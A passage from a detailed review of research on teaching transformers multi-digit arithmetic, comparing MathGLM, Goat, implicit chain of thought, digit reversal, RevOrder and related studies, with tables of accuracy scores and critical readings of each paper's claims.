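| 2D×2D | 85.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
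| 3D×3D | 77.8 | 91.4 | 93.7 | 98.3 |
| 4D×4D | 79.7 | 80.4 | 90.0 | 94.9 |
| 5D×5D | 41.6 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 89.9 |

MathGLM-2B meets the 95% standard for reliability when multiplying numbers of up to three digits, and narrowly misses it with four digits, at 94.9%. Goat, which writes out partial products, scored nearly 97% on both 4D×4D and 5D×5D. But MathGLM-2B's score is remarkable for direct answers, because Liu and Low's model got no 4D×4D products right without written steps. This suggests the task may not be unlearnable. The score is also far above those of generally trained models of this size, such as Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 26.5% on 3D×3D in Bolton and colleagues' test.

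Goat and MathGLM weren't given quite the same questions. BIG-bench multiplication questions are written in English, such as "What is 324 times 87332?" (quoted in *IGC*, Dietz and Klakow, 2025). Goat had to find the numbers in the sentence, but MathGLM's arithmetic models were trained without any English sentences, so Yang and colleagues presumably turned each question into a bare expression first.

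If the script did limit whole numbers to 10,000, the 5D×5D problems also had longer factors than nearly all the numbers in the expressions it generated. That could explain some of the drop in the last row, but not why the 500-million-parameter model did so much worse than MathGLM-2B, since both trained on the same dataset. MathGLM-2B got about 15% more updates, but the two models differ mainly in width.

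In the abstract, Yang and colleagues write that the 2-billion-parameter model performs multi-digit arithmetic "with almost 100% accuracy". This is a fair description of its addition, subtraction and division. On separate tests of these operations, most with 100 problems, it scored between 96% and 100% whether the numbers were whole numbers, decimals, fractions, percentages or negative numbers. Its scores for multiplication were lower:

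| Type of number | GPT-4 (%) | MathGLM-2B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 9 | 84 |
| Decimals | 0 | 33 |
| Fractions | 5.63 | 85.92 |
| Percentages | 0 | 97 |
| Negative numbers | 7 | 98 |

The abstract contrasts MathGLM's "almost 100%" accuracy with GPT-4's score of 4.3% on multi-digit multiplication. The 4.3% figure matches the average of GPT-4's five scores in this table. MathGLM-2B's five scores average 79.6%, so it was far better than GPT-4 at multiplying but not close to perfect.

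Some of the differences between rows probably come from the choice of problems. A minus sign hardly changes the work of multiplying two numbers, yet the model scored 98% with negative numbers and 84% with positive ones. The negative numbers may have been shorter. With only 100 problems per row, chance could also move a score by several points.

### More data and larger models

Yang and colleagues trained models on 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 million records to see how accuracy depends on the amount of data. MathGLM-2B did better than the smaller models at every dataset size. All the models improved with more data, and the larger ones improved more. From these results, they estimated how accuracy on mixed expressions rises with the logarithm of model size. They then trained a 6-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy matched their prediction.

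This trend is for all the operations combined, and multiplication follows it less smoothly. On 5D×5D problems, going from 10 million to 500 million parameters raised accuracy by 18 points, and going to 2 billion raised it by another 30. Addition needed far fewer parameters. The 10-million-parameter model already got 99.2% of five-digit additions right, but only 84% of one-digit additions. Yang and colleagues don't comment on that odd result, but small numbers may have been rare in the training data.

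### Numbers of up to 12 digits

After the main training, Yang and colleagues added 50,000 records with numbers of 5 to 12 digits and continued training for another 20,000 updates. They then tested the two largest models on mixed expressions with numbers of each length.

| Digits | MathGLM-500M (%) | MathGLM-2B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.44 | 85.16 |
| 6 | 79.58 | 78.17 |
| 7 | 71.19 | 73.73 |
| 8 | 64.62 | 67.69 |
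| 9 | 66.66 | 69.60 |
| 10 | 49.55 | 65.77 |
| 11 | 42.98 | 57.89 |
| 12 | 27.38 | 41.05 |

GPT-4 never scored above 10% in this test, though its scores suggest that it answered only about 30 problems of each length. MathGLM-2B gets many long calculations right, but it fails on three out of ten expressions at nine digits, just past the eight-digit limit that Yang and colleagues wanted to disprove.

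In *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses these figures to argue the opposite of the paper's title. A pocket calculator would score 100% in every row, while MathGLM's accuracy falls steadily as the numbers get larger and the training examples become sparser. Marcus concludes that the model generalises by similarity to its training examples and never learns the algorithm for multiplication. He treats the table as a test of multiplication alone, but the expressions mix several operations.

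The decline shows that the model hasn't learned a procedure that works equally well at every length, but the low scores at the bottom of the table also have other causes. The model saw only one record with longer numbers for every thousand in the original dataset. Errors also accumulate over an expression. If the model gets each of five operations right 84% of the time, its final answer is right only about 42% of the time. Marcus extends his conclusion to language models in general, but later results count against that. The three models that Mohsenvand tested in 2026 multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits without a mistake.

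### Fine-tuning GLM on word problems

The other half of the project used Ape210K, a collection of 210,488 Chinese primary-school problems. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2020) took them from a company's online teaching service and set aside 5,000 for testing. In one problem, the pupil has to find the number of chickens in a cage where chickens and rabbits have 274 feet in total and there are 23 more chickens than rabbits. The dataset gives the equation x = (274 + 23 × 4)/(2 + 4) and the answer, 61.

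Yang and colleagues rewrote the solutions to include the calculation. The equation would continue with (274 + 92)/(2 + 4), 366/(2 + 4), 366/6 and finally 61. They fine-tuned six models on the rewritten solutions and measured how often each wrote a correct expression and how often it reached the correct answer.

| Starting model | Correct answer before (%) | Correct expression after (%) | Correct answer after (%) |
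|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Large (335 million) | 0 | 62.00 | 50.80 |
| GLM-6B | 3.94 | 64.60 | 48.06 |
| GLM-10B | 0 | 69.08 | 58.68 |
| GLM2-6B | 31.42 | 52.24 | 45.48 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 6 | 58.52 | 42.28 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 31.70 | 50.38 | 43.14 |

The fine-tuned GLM-10B came close to GPT-4 (59.57%) and was well ahead of ChatGPT (39.78%). On a smaller test set, with about 100 problems for each of six school grades, it beat ChatGPT in every grade and GPT-4 in the last two.

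These scores depend on reading at least as much as on calculating. GLM-10B failed to write a correct expression for about 31% of the problems and lost roughly another 10 points to calculation errors, so about three quarters of its failures happened before it did any arithmetic. When Yang and colleagues sorted its mistakes by type, misunderstanding the question was the most common.

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues trained a much smaller network to write only the equation and used a program to calculate the answer. This approach scored 70.20% on the same dataset, compared with 58.68% for GLM-10B, which did the arithmetic itself.

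The rise from 0% to 58.68% also overstates how much GLM-10B learned about mathematics. A model can score zero because it doesn't give its answer in the expected form. Dietz and Klakow saw this when they fine-tuned a Llama model on simple arithmetic questions. Every version started at zero because of trivial formatting mistakes and improved rapidly once it had learned the template. GLM-10B had some arithmetic skill before fine-tuning, since it scored 14.96% on MATH 401.

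Yang and colleagues conclude that larger models do better on word problems, but the evidence is mixed. GLM-Large got more answers right than any of the 6-billion-parameter models, which are about 18 times its size. GLM2-6B and ChatGLM2-6B started with the highest scores but ended up among the weakest. Yang and colleagues suggest that chat training may have damaged the ChatGLM models' abilities, but that wouldn't explain GLM2-6B's result, since they don't list it as a chat model.

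### The effect of steps and data on word problems

When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-10B on the original solutions, without the calculation steps, it wrote a correct expression for 71.38% of the problems but reached the correct answer for only 41.24%. Adding the steps raised answer accuracy to 58.68%. This is a gain of 17.44 percentage points, or 42.29% relative to the lower score, though they call it "an impressive absolute gain of 42.29%". The gains they report for the other models must be relative too, since the 53.96% they give for GLM2-6B is more than that model's entire score after fine-tuning.

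They also varied the number of training problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training problems | GLM-Large | GLM-6B | GLM-10B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.32 | 12.84 | 3.68 |
| 10,000 | 7.14 | 19.78 | 6.36 |
| 20,000 | 10.36 | 21.89 | 9.62 |
| 50,000 | 18.32 | 26.40 | 16.78 |
| 100,000 | 25.98 | 31.44 | 22.20 |
| 200,000 | 35.68 | 34.00 | 38.10 |

GLM-10B scores 38.10% in the last row and 58.68% in the main results, though the two should roughly match because 200,000 problems is almost the whole training set. Yang and colleagues don't explain the gap, but they may have run this experiment on the original solutions. All three models' scores in the last row are within about three points of their scores without steps: 41.24% for GLM-10B and, calculated from the reported gains, about 36.8% for GLM-Large and 32.5% for GLM-6B.

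If that is right, the table shows how quickly the models learn to read a problem and write the answer without working through the calculation. GLM-10B was the weakest of the three until the final doubling of the data raised its score by 16 points, so its accuracy was still rising steeply when it reached the full dataset.

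## Is multiplication without written steps really unlearnable?

When Liu and Low trained LLaMA to answer four-digit by four-digit multiplication problems directly, its accuracy stayed at zero. MathGLM-2B, which also answers directly, got 94.9% of such problems right. Both models are transformers that read numbers one digit at a time and write the leading digit first, so direct multiplication of four-digit numbers isn't beyond transformers in general. Something about Goat's model, data or training must explain its failure.

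### Model size, data and LoRA

Model size isn't the reason, since LLaMA-7B is more than three times as large as MathGLM-2B, and even MathGLM-10M scored 79.7%. The number of trained parameters doesn't explain it either. Goat's LoRA settings give roughly 70 million trained parameters, seven times as many as MathGLM-10M has in total. LoRA could still have mattered because it changed only LLaMA's attention layers. Liu and Low don't report training the whole model, so we can't tell from their results whether it did.

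The amount of data is a more promising explanation. The 9,000 four-digit numbers form 81 million ordered pairs, and five-digit numbers form 8.1 billion. A model that had seen most of these pairs could answer from memory. A million examples, the size of Goat's training set, would cover only about 1% of the four-digit pairs.

MathGLM's 50 million records may have covered far more, depending on whether its whole numbers stopped at 10,000 or at 99,999. The paper is inconsistent on this. Suppose every record contained one product of two whole numbers picked uniformly at random from the allowed range. With a limit of 10,000, the records would include about 39% of all 4D×4D pairs, or 63% if the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. With a limit of 99,999, most products would be 5D×5D, and the records would include only about 0.5% of the 4D×4D pairs. The lower limit seems more likely, because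 none of the training expressions that Yang and colleagues print starts with a five-digit whole number.

However, memorisation can't fully explain MathGLM-2B's accuracy. The model got 89.9% of five-digit by five-digit multiplication problems right, but its training set would have covered only about 6% of the possible pairs even if every record had contained ten such problems.

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) reports a cleaner test, in which three sizes of GPT-2 were fine-tuned on 808,000 4D×4D problems with direct answers. These problems cover 1% of the possible pairs. The test used the same BIG-bench problems as Goat's, and none of them were in the training data. GPT-2 Medium did best, with 76% right, compared with 34% for GPT-2 Large and 29% for GPT-2 Small. A dataset smaller than Goat's was therefore enough for partial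 success. On 5D×5D, with another 808,000 examples, all three models scored only 1% or 2%. MathGLM's much larger dataset may explain why it did better on problems of that size.

Deng and colleagues gave the GPT-2 models one advantage over Goat by reversing the digits, so that 408 became 804. Carries move from right to left, so a model that writes the units first has already written the digits to the right of each carry when it needs that carry. Reversal may have helped GPT-2, but MathGLM managed without it.

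The format of the problem can matter even more than this. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 100 million parameters on 300,000 examples and got essentially perfect direct answers for numbers of up to 12 digits. They say a model trained the usual way would have failed at four digits. They changed how a model keeps track of each digit's position, either inside the model or in the way the problem is written. The training examples covered practically none of the roughly 8 × 10²³ pairs of 12-digit numbers.

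*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) compares three ways of encoding position, with four training runs for each. Without written steps, none of the models learned multiplication, even for numbers of the lengths they had trained on, with a partial exception when one of the two numbers was short. One of the three methods, position coupling, gives related digits the same position label. Cho and colleagues had earlier used it to multiply long numbers by two-digit numbers, a task that Liu and Low class as unlearnable for LLaMA. Cho's models trained on numbers of up to 40 digits and could then handle 100 digits or more.

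### Working out one middle digit

The digits in the middle of a product are the hardest to get right. In 3847 × 6592 = 25359424, the thousands digit is 9. To find it, a person working from right to left multiplies pairs of digits, adds the products that belong in each column, and carries the tens to the next column.

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
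| Units | 7×2 = 14 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 4×2 + 7×9 = 71 | 1 | 72 | 2 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 8×2 + 4×9 + 7×5 = 87 | 7 | 94 | 4 | 9 |
| Thousands | 3×2 + 8×9 + 4×5 + 7×6 = 140 | 9 | 149 | 9 | 14 |

The thousands digit depends on the four products in its column and, through the carry, on the six products to the right, which together involve 10 of the 16 digit pairs. A model that computed all four products in the column but ignored the carry would write 0 instead of 9. The next digit to the left depends on 13 pairs.

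The first and last digits of the answer are easier. The units digit depends only on 7 × 2, and a rough estimate of the product usually gives the leading digit. Since 3800 × 6600 is about 25 million, the answer almost certainly starts with a 2. A model can learn these shortcuts and get many digits right without learning to multiply.

Once a model has the column total, 149, it can take the last digit as its answer for that column, carry the 14, and ignore the ten products. Goat's written partial products and running totals similarly summarise earlier steps. A model that answers directly has to learn to compute such totals internally, from questions and answers that don't show that the totals would be useful.

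### Removing the steps during training

One way to supply that information is to train a model on written steps and then remove them. Deng, Prasad and colleagues call the result implicit chain of thought, because the model learns from intermediate steps but doesn't write them when it answers.

Deng and colleagues' first method used a "teacher" model that writes out its working. They trained another model to predict the teacher's internal states from the question alone, and a third to turn those states into an answer. This raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers from 2% to 96%. GPT-2 Small, with half as many layers, reached 10%. They suggested it might have too few layers for the calculation.

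A simpler method showed that it had enough. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with a model that writes all its working and removed the working a little at a time. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write the partial products 48 and 360 before the answer 408, all with their digits reversed:

- 8 4 + 0 6 3, then 8 0 4
- 4 + 0 6 3, then 8 0 4
- + 0 6 3, then 8 0 4

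This continues until only 8 0 4 is left. At each stage, the model has to make up for the missing token internally, but it can still write the rest.

Removing tokens changes what the model has to predict, which made training unstable at first. To stabilise it, Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer, the part of the training program that tracks recent updates, whenever they removed another token. They also removed a few extra tokens about 2% of the time to make the move to the next stage less abrupt. Accuracy fell when they left out either measure or removed tokens twice as fast.

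They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, with 808,000 training examples for each length. The table gives the percentage of exact answers.

| Training | 4D×4D | 5D×5D | 7D×7D | 9D×9D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Written steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Steps removed gradually | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |

The final model answers as directly as the one in the first row and has the same design and number of parameters. GPT-2 Small was therefore large enough to multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps, but ordinary training on direct answers didn't teach it to. At 11D×11D, the method couldn't remove all of the written steps. With some of them removed, the model still got more than 70% right and answered four times as fast as with the full working.

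### Inside a model that learned to multiply

Bai, Pres and colleagues, in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, used the same method to find out what the successful models do differently. They chose the smallest case in which ordinary training failed and gradual removal worked, multiplying two four-digit numbers with a two-layer transformer that had four attention heads per layer. They trained both versions on the same 80,800 problems, again with the digits reversed.

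The model whose steps were removed got every test problem right after 13 passes through the data. The one trained on direct answers got only about 1% right, even after 60 passes, though it got about 81% of individual digits right. A 12-layer model with eight heads per layer did no better.

Bai and colleagues call the direct-answer training "standard fine-tuning", but they started their models from random weights to rule out any help from pretraining. The low score also depends on their setup. GPT-2 Small, which also has 12 layers, reached 29% in Deng and colleagues' test, but it had been pretrained and saw ten times as many examples. Either difference could account for the gap.

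The model learned the units, the tens and the leading digit almost at once, and the hundreds later, but it never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit. By then these four digits were the only remaining source of error, so every update was directed at them, yet their error stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled into a local optimum, a state in which small changes no longer help even though a much better solution exists.

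To compare the two models, they changed one digit of the question and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. Only the successful model's middle digits responded properly to the early digits they depend on. They also trained a linear formula to read the column total from each model's internal state. It was much more accurate on the successful model, which suggests that this model had learned to keep track of totals such as the 149 in the example above.

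The successful model collects the products in two stages. In the first layer, each attention head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about the pair at the current position in the text. The second layer retrieves this information from the positions where the relevant pairs are stored. For example, the hundreds digit of 3847 × 6592 depends on 8 × 2, 4 × 9 and 7 × 5, as well as the carry. The model stores information about 4 × 9 and 7 × 5 when it processes the 5 in 6592, and retrieves it when it generates the answer. This lets two layers replace a much longer written calculation.

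Bai and colleagues also found that the model represents digits in a regular arrangement. When they plotted its final internal states in three dimensions, the ten digits formed a prism, with the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at those of the other. Six wave-like functions of the digit, including one that separates odd from even, account for 99% of the variation in these states. They also report a perfect fit with all ten such functions, but ten functions can fit any ten values. The failed model's states showed no obvious pattern. The difference is striking, but it doesn't show that a model needs the prism to multiply.

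Their remedy is better evidence that the column totals matter. They trained a new two-layer model on direct answers and attached an extra output to two of its attention heads to predict the column total at each digit of the answer. They added the squared error of these predictions to the training loss. The model reached 99% accuracy on four-digit by four-digit multiplication without seeing any written steps. It learned the digits at both ends of the answer first and worked inwards.

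The remedy gives the model intermediate results as numbers to predict instead of text to write. It works only because the researchers already knew which totals multiplication needs, a limitation that Bai and colleagues acknowledge. But it shows that a very small transformer can learn direct multiplication from 80,800 examples when it is also trained to predict those totals.

The paper's account of MathGLM is misleading, however. Bai and colleagues write that fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model "still plateaus at 95% accuracy", and cite this as a sign that larger models don't solve the problem. But Yang and colleagues trained MathGLM-2B from scratch rather than fine-tuning it. They also don't report that its 4D×4D accuracy had stopped improving, and they found that larger models did better. A score of 95% on direct answers is a strong reason to doubt that ordinary training always gets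 stuck.

MathGLM may have avoided the trap because its training data was more varied. Bai and colleagues' models saw only four-digit by four-digit problems, while MathGLM's data included calculations as simple as 9 × 9 = 81. Short products could have taught it to combine a few pairs of digits before it had to combine many. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, and their dataset was also about 600 times as large, which could explain the difference instead.

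### Numerical precision

A model also needs to represent its intermediate results accurately. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, and engineers often use fewer bits to save memory. The float32 format uses 32 bits, bfloat16 uses 16, and int4 uses four, which allows only 16 different values. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied how reduced precision affects direct answers in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*.

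Their main theorem concerns transformers with a fixed number of layers in which every internal number has a fixed number of bits. As the numbers to be multiplied get longer, such a model's width has to grow faster than any polynomial in the number of digits. If the number of bits can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, the width only has to grow with the square of the number of digits, still with a fixed number of layers.

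The proof of the first part compares low-precision transformers to a class of shallow logic circuits. Such circuits need an impractical number of gates to tell whether more than half of a long string of bits are ones, and anything that can multiply long numbers can also solve this problem. For the second part, Feng and colleagues designed a transformer that gathers all the digits in one place, multiplies every pair, adds up the columns and resolves the carries. It then writes the answer starting with the leading digit, as Goat and MathGLM do. Baliga and Kim's proof that a simplified transformer needs long written working doesn't apply, because one attention head in this design blends all the digits of both numbers.

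The theorems fit Goat's results quite well. They show that a low-precision transformer of reasonable size can add two numbers but can't add many long numbers at once or multiply long numbers, and Liu and Low found a similar pattern in LLaMA. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the theorems describe what happens as numbers get very long and don't set a limit for four digits. They also concern what a model can compute, and a model may fail to learn something it could compute.

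Feng and colleagues tested shorter numbers. They trained small transformers from scratch on 51.2 million generated problems, using either float32 or bfloat16. With bfloat16, accuracy on decimal multiplication fell markedly at three digits for three-layer models and at four digits for five-layer models. This may be because bfloat16 represents every whole number up to 256 exactly but rounds many larger ones, and the thousands column of 9999 × 9999 adds up to 350. A network can spread a total over several internal numbers, so this isn't a strict limit.

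They then fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, a later and slightly larger relative of Goat's base model, on 60,000 multiplication problems using one- to nine-digit numbers. They trained one version with LoRA in bfloat16 and another with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model compressed to four bits. They tested both on direct answers, using 1,000 problems for each length from one to five digits. Accuracy was lower at four bits, both before and after fine-tuning. On some of their arithmetic tasks, the fine-tuned four-bit model was still less accurate than the bfloat16 model had been before fine-tuning.

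For comparison, they asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini for direct answers to multiplication problems of the same lengths. The scores are percentages.

| Digits in each number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 76.6 | 21.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 97.5 | 44.7 | 7.6 | 0.7 |

The LLaMA experiment shows that compression harms arithmetic, but it isn't a close test of the theorem. The theorem limits the precision of the numbers a network calculates with, while QLoRA mainly compresses its stored weights. Even the more precise version used bfloat16, the low-precision format in the experiments with small models. Since Liu and Low don't list numerical precision among Goat's training settings, it is hard to say whether precision contributed to its score of zero.

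### What "unlearnable" can mean

A two-layer transformer can do 4D×4D multiplication directly, so parameters that perform the task exist. Training can still fail to find them, as it did with Bai and colleagues' models. But the same design succeeded when they changed the training, and MathGLM came close to 95% without any such change.

Liu and Low's label "unlearnable" is narrower, and fair if it means that one model could not learn to give direct answers with a particular dataset and training method. Their further suggestion, that GPT-4's failures may show such tasks to be extremely hard "even with extensive training", goes beyond this evidence.

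It is still unclear which change would have made Goat's direct answers accurate. The successful models differed from Goat in several ways at once, including the amount of data, the order of the digits and the number of trainable layers. Varying these one at a time, starting from Liu and Low's setup, would show which mattered.

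## What did later fine-tunes change, and did they need less data?

Goat writes each partial product and running total from the leading digit, so the model has to work out all the carries before it writes anything. To address this, some later fine-tunes had the model write the lowest digit first, and others had it write the carries down. Several did better than Goat or used far fewer examples, though their base models and test problems differ too much for an exact comparison.

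### Writing the lowest digit first

In 4827 + 1176 = 6003, a model that starts with the leading digit needs all eight digits of the question to get it right. The thousands digits add up to 5, or 6 with a carry from the hundreds. The hundreds digits, 8 and 1, and the tens digits, 2 and 7, both add up to 9, so each pair produces a carry only if it receives one from the right. The units, 7 and 6, add up to 13, which sends a carry through both columns and turns the 5 into a 6.

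With the order reversed, the model writes 3006, one column at a time:

| Column | Sum | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 6 = 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 2 + 7 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 6 | 0 |

A model that writes the sum in reverse, units first, doesn't write the carries, but it can recover each one from the column it has just finished. For example, if the tens digits add up to 9 and the model wrote 0, that column must have received a carry and passed one on. Zhang-Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse That Number! Decoding Order Matters in Arithmetic Learning* that each new digit therefore depends on only five others: two in its own column, two in the previous column, and the digit just written. Five digits have 100,000 possible combinations, however long the numbers are. In the ordinary order, the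 thousands digit depends on eight digits, which have 100 million possible combinations.

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) had already proposed this format for addition. Small models needed far fewer examples with it, and their accuracy jumped somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. *Chain of Thought in Order* describes an automatic search that found the same format for multiplication. The search trains a model on answers in many orders and keeps those with which its error falls fastest early in training.

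For addition, though, digit order may matter less than it seems. *Number Cookbook* (2024) points out that the next column to the right is usually enough to tell whether there is a carry. The model has to look further only if that column's digits add up to exactly 9, which happens for one pair in ten. Sums such as 44445 + 55556, where it has to look all the way to the last column, are very rare.

Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had an AI agent write extra attention heads and neurons into two small Qwen models instead of training them. The modified models got every test sum right, with numbers of up to 30 digits. They can fail when five to eight consecutive columns each add up to 9, but random numbers seldom contain such a run.

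Carries are harder to predict in multiplication than in addition. When a model multiplies a long number by 7, the next digit settles the carry only if it is 0, 3, 6 or 9. Otherwise the carry depends on digits further to the right. The results in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this, though they come from small one-layer transformers trained from scratch, not from fine-tunes of pretrained models. A model with three attention heads got 99.9% of additions right with the answer written in the ordinary order. On products of a long number and a single digit, it scored 89.8% in that order and 99.8% with the answer reversed.

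Reversal alone didn't help when both factors had several digits, but it did in combination with written steps or extra layers:

| Change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Reversed answer | 0 |
| More layers | 79.1 |
| Written steps | 80.2 |
| Reversed answer and written steps | 99.6 |
| Reversed answer and more layers | 99.9 |

The last result is surprisingly good for a model that writes no intermediate steps. Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 models had failed almost completely at multiplying two five-digit numbers after training on direct answers with the digits reversed. Qiu and colleagues appear to have used five-digit numbers too, with about 320,000 training examples, but they don't say how many layers the deeper model had.

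### RevOrder

In *RevOrder*, Shen, Shen and Zhu (2024) applied reversal to written steps like Goat's. They fine-tuned TinyLLaMA, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on script-generated equations.

They also proposed measuring a step's difficulty by its count of sequential intermediate digits (CSID), the number of digits that the model needs in order to predict the next one but can't find in the text so far. In 123 + 179 = 302, the leading 3 depends on carries from the tens and the units, so the count is 2. They put the count for directly multiplying two n-digit numbers at up to 6n² + n, or 100 for four-digit numbers. Goat's steps reduce this, but the count still grows with the length of the numbers because each sum starts with its leading digit. With reversed digits, the count never exceeds 1.

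To test the measure, Shen, Shen and Zhu trained models of different sizes to add 15-digit numbers. Accuracy fell as the longest run of consecutive carries grew. Larger models were more accurate, although size helped less with the longest runs. However, MathGLM-2B's direct answers show that a model can still do tasks with a high count.

In RevOrder's format, the working for 23 × 1235 looks like this, with "r|" marking a reversed number:

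- 23 × 1000 + 23 × 200 + 23 × 30 + 23 × 5
- r|00032 + r|0064 + r|096 + r|511
- r|00672 + r|508
- r|50482
- 28405

At each step, the model adds neighbouring terms in pairs, whereas Goat adds only the first two and copies the rest. With six partial products, the model writes 12 numbers in all, compared with 21 for Goat.

Even with reversal, the model has to estimate each digit of the quotient in division, so Shen, Shen and Zhu trained it to correct wrong estimates. For 948 ÷ 12, it might try 8 as the first digit, calculate that 948 − 960 is negative, write "W" and try 7. About half of the divisions in the training data included a mistake of this kind. Without such mistakes in the training data, accuracy on 12D÷6D fell from about 99% to 84%.

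On the hardest problems that Liu and Low had used, the smaller model did better than Goat:

| Problem | Goat (%) | RevOrder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5D×5D | 96.7 | 100 |
| 6D×6D | 96.8 | 100 |
| 4D×8D | 88.1 | 100 |
| 12D÷6D | 89.3 | 99.4 |

Each RevOrder score comes from 1,000 problems, so a score of 100% suggests a true error rate below about 0.3%. RevOrder's test, like MathGLM's, differs slightly from Goat's because the model was trained on bare equations.

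The saving in data is less clear than the gain in accuracy. Shen, Shen and Zhu's full training set had 1.7 million equations, with products of numbers of up to eight digits. They report that 500,000 equations, half the size of Goat's dataset, were enough for a perfect score on BIG-bench, where numbers have at most five digits. However, they normally train on the data three times, which would make 1.5 million training examples, while Goat was trained on its million equations only once. They also wrongly credit Goat with 1.7 million equations and wrongly describe MathGLM-2B as a fine-tune of GLM.

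### Five thousand multiplications

Zhang-Li and colleagues used far fewer examples. They trained on 5,000 problems each for addition, subtraction and multiplication, in which the longer number had 5 to 12 digits. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, which has nearly twice as many parameters as Goat's base model. Their model answered additions and subtractions directly, with the digits reversed, and wrote out steps for multiplication.

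The steps resemble multiplication on paper. For 34 × 12, the model multiplies 12 by 4 and gets 48. Later products can't change the units digit, so it sets the 8 aside and keeps the 4. It then multiplies 12 by 3, adds the 4 to get 40, and puts the 8 back on the end to make 408. All these numbers appear with their digits reversed.

The most informative experiment trained the model on multiplication alone, with the same 5,000 problems in different formats. The scores are for three epochs.

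| Format | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answers, either order | didn't learn |
| An earlier, more detailed scratchpad | 39.3 |
| The new steps, ordinary order | 52.7 |
| The new steps, reversed | 91.6 |

The last two rows differ only in digit order, so reversing the digits accounts for a gain of 39 percentage points. The reversal mainly reduced carrying mistakes. In a separate run on all three operations, the model with the detailed scratchpad made 236 errors in running totals and 140 in partial products, compared with 22 and 77 for the model with reversed steps.

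Zhang-Li and colleagues also looked at which earlier digits the model attended to and concluded that it adds much as a person does. The finished model may add that way, but such models don't learn addition as people do. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers learning to add four numbers mastered the highest digits first, even when both the question and the answer were reversed.

A score of 91.6% falls short of the 95% needed for reliability. The model trained on all three operations scored 88.5% on multiplication overall. Its accuracy ranged from 96.0% when the longer factor had six or eight digits to 76.8% when it had 12. There were only about 125 problems of each length, so small differences mean little. Zhang-Li and colleagues didn't test Goat, and the second factor in their problems could be shorter than the first, so the 96.0% at six digits isn't directly comparable with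 Goat's 96.8% on 6D×6D.

The examples are also long, at about 540 tokens each, or 2.7 million tokens for all 5,000 multiplications. Even so, 5,000 problems is a very small set for numbers of this length, and training on it made the model close to reliable.

### Writing the carries down

A model can also write numbers in the usual digit order if it writes out every carry. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B to do this. Its working for 3773 × 20 includes the line "7*2=14, digit 4, carry 1". They trained it for one epoch on 90,000 examples for each combination of lengths, such as 4D×4D, and its accuracy was nearly perfect. When it answered directly, without working, the same model began to struggle at 3D×3D and failed completely on larger numbers.

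The model did about as well when Zhu and colleagues removed all words, such as "digit" and "carry", from its working and left only numbers and symbols. It mostly computed its answer from the numbers it had written, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 had sometimes reached a correct answer after wrong working. When the researchers changed a carry from 2 to 4 in the working for 8493 × 7, the model's result changed from 59451 to 59471, as the altered carry required. It sometimes ignored such changes when multiplying by 1, where it could just copy the other number.

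### The same training on different models

How much a fine-tune gains from its examples depends heavily on the base model. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained several small models to multiply two four-digit numbers by writing out partial products and running totals. Each model trained for 10,000 updates with four examples per update, so it saw at most 40,000 different problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then got 92% of 1,000 test problems right, while Llama-3.2-1B got 2.0%. Wu and colleagues say only that accuracy was low before training.

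They suspect that Qwen's earlier training in mathematics explains the difference. Bolton and colleagues compared similar models that nobody had fine-tuned for the test. On the same 16,991 products, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 50.4%, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 25.0% despite having twice as many parameters. Tokenization may contribute, because Llama 3 models treat numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, while Qwen splits every number into digits.

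Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model could learn to correct itself. They inserted mistakes, each followed by a correction, into a fifth of the worked answers. This raised multiplication accuracy by less than five points. When they gave Qwen errors of the kind it makes itself, it detected 78% of them but corrected only 40%, often repeating the same mistake instead.

Another Llama model struggled with a much easier task. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, taught Llama-3.2-3B to multiply numbers of four to six digits by a single digit. They first trained it on the parts of the calculation:

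- all 100 products of two single digits, along with 1,000 small additions
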